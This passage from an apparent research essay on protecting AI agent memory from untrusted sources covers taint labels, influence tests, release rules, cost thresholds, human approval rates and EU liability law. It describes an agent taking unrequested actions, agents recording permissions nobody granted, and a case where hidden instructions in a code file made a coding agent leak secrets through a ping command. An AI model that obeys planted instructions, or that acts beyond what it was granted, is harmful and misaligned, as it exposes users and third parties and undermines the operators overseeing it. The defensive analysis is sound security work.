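These results count strongly against showing the same warning on every note, but the monitor can keep a label without showing it and ask the user only when a consequential action depends on a tainted value. More precise labels also help. In another experiment, Zhan and colleagues had a model pick out the message that mainly supported each memory, and software assigned a label based on that message's sender. Forbidden actions fell from 16.9 percent to zero, while completion of permitted tasks barely changed,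 from 39.7 to 40.0 percent. The method could still miss a page that had only influenced what the agent chose to write.

A busy operator may still receive too many requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that every method in commercial use for reducing them either trusted more actions automatically or relied on a correctly configured sandbox. A passed influence test could give a more selective reason to skip a request when a mistake would do little harm. The monitor can keep the label, store the test result with it, and apply a policy that skips the request for those actions when a note has passed. If the test later proves faulty, the operator can withdraw the policy, which restores the restriction on every note that passed and everything the agent derived from it, but doesn't recall reports already sent to the contractor.

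## Who bears the risk, and which uses of memory a test could clear

Between clearing labels automatically and refusing ever to rely on a test, an operator can treat a passed test as evidence inside a release rule. Someone with authority over the agent's memory adopts the rule in advance and answers for its mistakes. The rule lists the uses it covers, the monitor records every time it applies, and the permission ends on a set date or as soon as its author withdraws it. For the server agent, the rule might be:

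> Until 31 March, the Head of Operations allows the agent to answer staff questions about backup times without asking for confirmation, using any note that passed the current influence test. These notes keep their taint labels for all other purposes.

Before the agent opens the stranger's page, this settles who may release what, where and when. The stranger can still affect whether a note passes the test, but can't add a use to the list or move the date back to a later one.

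The rule endorses the note for one purpose but leaves its taint label in place. It still gives people who want automatic clearing most of the benefit, because the agent no longer stops to ask about backup times. It also satisfies people who insist on a trusted decision, because the decision comes from a named person who has accepted responsibility for the test's errors in that use.

The expiry date prompts the operator to measure the false-pass rate again, and it limits how many times a bad note can do harm before someone reviews the rule.

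The monitor has to apply the rule before a session can read the note. *Structural Write-Path Control for Non-Formation in Agent Persistent Memory* describes a design where the agent's own program can't write to memory and every proposed entry must go through a single gate. In 150 attack trials with correct source labels, no rejected entry left a trace in memory. When the system instead stored entries before checking them, the rejected ones were visible until it removed them. The gate stopped protecting memory when attackers forged particular labels, so the operator would also need to keep test results where the agent can't alter them.

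### Room for such a rule in existing designs

FIDES, the planner by Costa and colleagues, could carry test results with few changes, because it requires only that labels form a lattice. It already pairs each security label with a data type, so a policy can treat a yes-or-no answer differently from free text. A designer could add the test result as a third part of the label, with "passed" below "untested". A text made from a passed note and an untested one would then count as untested.

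If a label recorded only "passed", a text made from ten passed notes would also count as passed, even though small influences add up. The label could instead list the tested notes that a text depends on, and the policy could refuse an action if the scores of those notes add up to too much. Labels can't just add their scores, because combining a label with itself must leave it unchanged and adding a score to itself doubles it, but lists can be combined without counting any note twice.

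FIDES can also apply different rules to different parts of one action. When the agent sends a message, the policy can require a trusted recipient but let the body depend on a web search. Costa and colleagues discuss an influence-based method as compatible with their framework, but that method regenerates the text, so they haven't approved of relabelling text that stays the same.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests research into graded labels, which would estimate how much information each output contains about each labelled input. The server note, for example, might have a high estimate for the runbook and a very low one for the web page. A policy could then set a different limit for each use. The paper requires that an authorised user, administrator or developer set the policy, and that the monitor keep checking actions after any relaxation. It also points out that narrowing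 a policy can't allow anything the policy used to forbid, provided enforcement is correct and unchanged. An operator who loses confidence in the test can therefore remove a use from the list without creating a new security gap.

*SPA* measured how many fewer tasks an agent completes under strict labels. The agent stores each result with its labels and restores them when a later query uses the result. Turning on the label checks reduced the share of tasks completed from 53.0 to 29.0 percent on AgentDojo, and from 62.5 to 35.3 percent on a version that spreads each task over several queries. The paper suggests recovering some of this loss through "scoped endorsement", which would mark data as more trusted only after an explicit check.

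An influence test could serve as that check, but it would probably recover little of the loss. The label checks mostly rejected plans that used data from an untrusted source in an action that required trusted data. In the paper's main example, a user has the agent save an invoice on Monday and tells it to pay the invoice on Tuesday. The account number comes from the invoice, so the saved note should fail an influence test whether the invoice is genuine or forged. The test doesn't check whether the account belongs to the supplier, which is what the user needs to know. It can help only when the source didn't influence the labeled text, and the experiments don't show how many of the rejected plans involved such text.

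### When the expected loss is small enough

Let q be the probability that an untrusted source harmfully influenced a note, given that the note passed the test. This probability differs from the false-pass rate because it also depends on how many notes were influenced to begin with. In the earlier example of 10,000 notes, q was 0.063 percent, the attacker's share of the cleared notes.

For each use, the operator should lift the restriction if

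q × H < K.

Here H is the total harm a bad note would do over all the times the agent is likely to retrieve it for that use before the permission expires. K is the burden of keeping the label over the same period, including confirmations and lost help. If the harm and the burden both recur at each retrieval, the number of retrievals doesn't matter. It does matter if one check by an employee could settle the question, because K then stays the same while H grows with each retrieval.

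Each confirmation costs an estimated 10 cents of the user's time, assuming a wage of $45 an hour. The estimate is based on an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which people supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Those who had to approve every action spent an average of 142 seconds on approvals, or about 8 seconds per action.

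The other numbers in the table are illustrative. In the low-harm case, the agent uses a note to tell employees when backups finish, and each wrong answer wastes $5 of someone's time. In the high-harm case, the agent uses a note to decide where to send the weekly report, and the first report that goes to the wrong person does $20,000 of damage.

| | Hour, used in answers | Address, used for reports |
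|---|---|---|
| Retrievals before the permission expires | 50 | 50 |
| Total harm from a bad note (H) | $250 | $20,000 |
| Expected loss if 0.063% of passed notes are bad | $0.16 | $12.62 |
| Expected loss if the attacker adapts and 0.50% are bad | $1.26 | $100.50 |
| Cost of 50 confirmations (K) | $5.00 | $5.00 |

The operator should let the agent use the hour without asking, even if the attacker adapts. The address should keep its restriction in both cases.

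The hour would not have needed a test. Before testing, 1% of the notes were the attacker's, so using every note untested would have an expected loss of $2.50, still less than the cost of asking. Under these assumptions, asking about untested notes costs more than it saves if a bad note does less than $10 of harm per use. For notes that have passed, that threshold rises to about $158. The test therefore changes the decision only when the harm per use is between $10 and about $158, or between $10 and about $20 if the attacker adapts.

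Including the cost of the test, which these figures leave out, would narrow the range further. Nobody knows q for a real agent, and an attacker has an incentive to raise it. An average is also a poor guide when a single loss could ruin someone, so an operator should refuse some uses because of H, however small q appears.

### How well people approve actions

The calculation so far assumes that a person who is asked will stop every bad action. Recent measurements suggest that people stop far fewer.

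Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest study. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the company's coding agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6 percent of these commands. The rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. A model that reviewed the same commands blocked 89 percent.

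Anthropic sells the product and published these results to explain why it was replacing most permission prompts with the model's review. The testers also worked in a test environment, with nothing of their own at risk. But the company's usage data support the same conclusion, since users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. They reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval. People may pay more attention to a few larger questions, although plans also give them more to disagree with.

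In Yan's study, seven of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. The participants had no professional software background, and those who reviewed each action separately approved 40.3 percent of the unrequested ones. Only 21 percent of participants allowed the assistant to post publicly that the user was travelling, but 88 percent allowed it to phone the airport.

Another group in the study wrote standing rules in advance, as someone writing a release rule would, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the system then prompted them about unrequested actions, they approved 66.8 percent. Yan assigned some later recruits only to this group, so the comparison isn't fully randomised. It still gives reason to doubt that adopting a rule in advance makes people more careful. A head of operations might do better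 than these participants, but this is untested.

If people catch a share s of bad actions, asking is worthwhile only when s × q × H is greater than K. If s is the 13.6 percent from Anthropic's study, 50 weekly confirmations of the address would cost $5 and prevent an expected loss of $1.72. A weekly click is therefore a poor safeguard, though this doesn't make it safe to use the address without asking. An employee could spend five minutes checking the address against the staff directory, at a cost of $3.75. If that caught 95 percent of wrong addresses, it would prevent an expected loss of about $12, and nobody would have to repeat it every week.

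An influence test might well do better than 13.6 percent, but it has no published false-pass rate to compare with that figure. Combining the test with human approval may help less than expected, because both can miss the same notes. If the page makes the agent pick the wrong one of two addresses in the runbook, an averaged score may not reveal the error, and the address will also look familiar to the person who approves the message.

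### Who saves the time and who suffers the loss

When an operator lifts a restriction, the operator and its staff face fewer confirmations and delays, but other people may bear the losses. For example, the server agent's reports might contain details of the company's customers, who didn't choose the agent, the test or the threshold.

The decision about the address can reverse if the company would bear only a tenth of the $20,000. Its own expected loss would be $1.26, so using the address without asking would look cheaper than paying $5 for confirmations. Customers would then bear an expected loss of $11.36 so that the company could save $5. H therefore has to include harm to everyone, and someone has to be able to require the operator to count that harm.

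Users can consent to risks to their own money and data, but not on behalf of the customers in the report. Even their own consent means little if nobody can tell them the false-pass rate. Feeling in control doesn't replace that information. Yan's participants felt about equally in control under all the designs tested, even though those who wrote their own rules stopped the fewest unrequested actions.

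A contract can move some of the loss to the party that chose the threshold. A company that buys an agent could require the vendor to publish false-pass rates under adaptive attack, report faults in the test, and pay for losses from wrongly cleared notes. A consumer usually has to accept the vendor's standard terms, and customers whose data leaks may have no contract with the vendor.

### What the new Product Liability Directive adds

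European law now gives some of these people a claim without a contract. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service on or after 9 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Software counts as a product even when it is supplied as an online service, and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). Claimants have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

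Whether a product is defective depends partly on its safety-relevant cybersecurity, and a manufacturer's liability doesn't fall because a hacker exploited a weakness. A vendor whose test let a stranger's instruction into trusted memory therefore probably couldn't reduce its liability by blaming the stranger. A manufacturer also can't escape liability by arguing that a defect arose later if a software update caused it, and that could include an update that loosened the test's threshold.

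An operator may also take on a manufacturer's liability. Mondaq's *Who's Liable Now?* notes that this can happen to a business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control. Adding a rule that removes taint labels might count as such a modification, though a court would have to decide.

The Directive would provide little compensation for the losses in the server example, because only natural persons can claim and the company isn't one. Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive* lists the damage covered as death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. The data must also be for non-professional use. A family might have a claim if an assistant acted on a wrongly cleared note and deleted their photographs. If it paid their rent into a stranger's account, the loss would be purely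 financial, a type of loss that isn't on the list.

Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and may presume a defect if it does not. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) advises businesses to preserve records about safety and decision-making. An operator that relies on influence tests should keep the scores, the threshold and the measured error rates, even though a claimant might use them against it.

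National law was still incomplete shortly before the deadline. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that in June 2026 only Hungary had adopted its legislation, while ten other member states had published drafts. Ireland had published no draft by 4 December. In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission is consulting on similar rules until 14 January 2027. A separate EU proposal on liability for AI would have covered more kinds of harm, but the European Commission withdrew it in late 2025. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) explains that national law still governs most of these claims, which can be complex to prove.

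### Uses of memory in order of stakes

An agent can show the user a note and its source without running any test. If an employee asks when backups finish, the server agent can quote its note and add that it wrote the note after reading a public web page. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as inconsequential by default, though they say a system can check those too. In *SPA*, the monitor checks each item before display and hides only those that the policy forbids. Passing a test is no reason to stop showing the source, because the employee may know something about the web page that the test can't measure.

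When the agent uses a note as background for an answer and doesn't show the source, a passed test can be enough to clear facts that would do limited harm if wrong. Testing is most likely to be worthwhile here, since the harm may fall in the range where a pass changes the decision. The release rule should exclude addresses, account numbers and commands, because an employee may act on those by hand.

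Notes can also guide a search, for example by suggesting which part of the runbook to read. Passing the test is probably enough for searches of internal documents, as long as anything the agent does because of the search remains subject to the note's label. Otherwise, a stranger could use the note to choose which trusted address the agent finds.

Searching the public web needs a stricter rule because the query leaves the company. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a similar oversight in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running ping, which checks whether another computer responds. Instructions hidden in a code file made the agent put secrets in the name of the computer it pinged, and looking up that name sent the secrets to the attacker.

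A passed test isn't enough to clear values in payments and messages. An attacker has the most to gain from changing a recipient or an account number, and one wrong value can do all the damage. The agent needs confirmation from a second trusted source or a careful check by a person. The body of a message to a known colleague is less sensitive, and a release rule could cover it if the message contains no instructions or payment details. An operator might also allow small payments based on a passed test alone, but would need to cap the total that each note can affect, because an attacker could otherwise collect many small sums.

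Standing instructions and skills (procedures the agent stores and reuses) need an even stricter rule. Nobody can estimate H for a procedure that the agent may apply to tasks that don't exist yet. A test may also fail to detect a missing step. The operator should have the agent rewrite these procedures from trusted sources, and someone responsible for the work should review them.

No influence test can justify a permission or a safety rule. A pass may show that the web page didn't create the permission, but it can't show that anyone with the authority granted it. The false permissions that Cerruti and colleagues observed arose without an attacker, so a test for untrusted influence would not have flagged them. The agent should read permissions from a record that only authorised people can change, and treat any mention of them in its own notes as a reminder to check that record.

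Releasing confidential text to outsiders requires declassification, and the test on the web page is irrelevant to that. The operator would have to test the runbook's influence instead, and the server note would fail because the backup hour comes from the runbook. Even a pass would be a weak basis for release, since withdrawing the rule can't undo a leak. The agent should write the public version using only public sources. If it has to include something confidential, the person responsible for that information should approve the exact text and its recipients.
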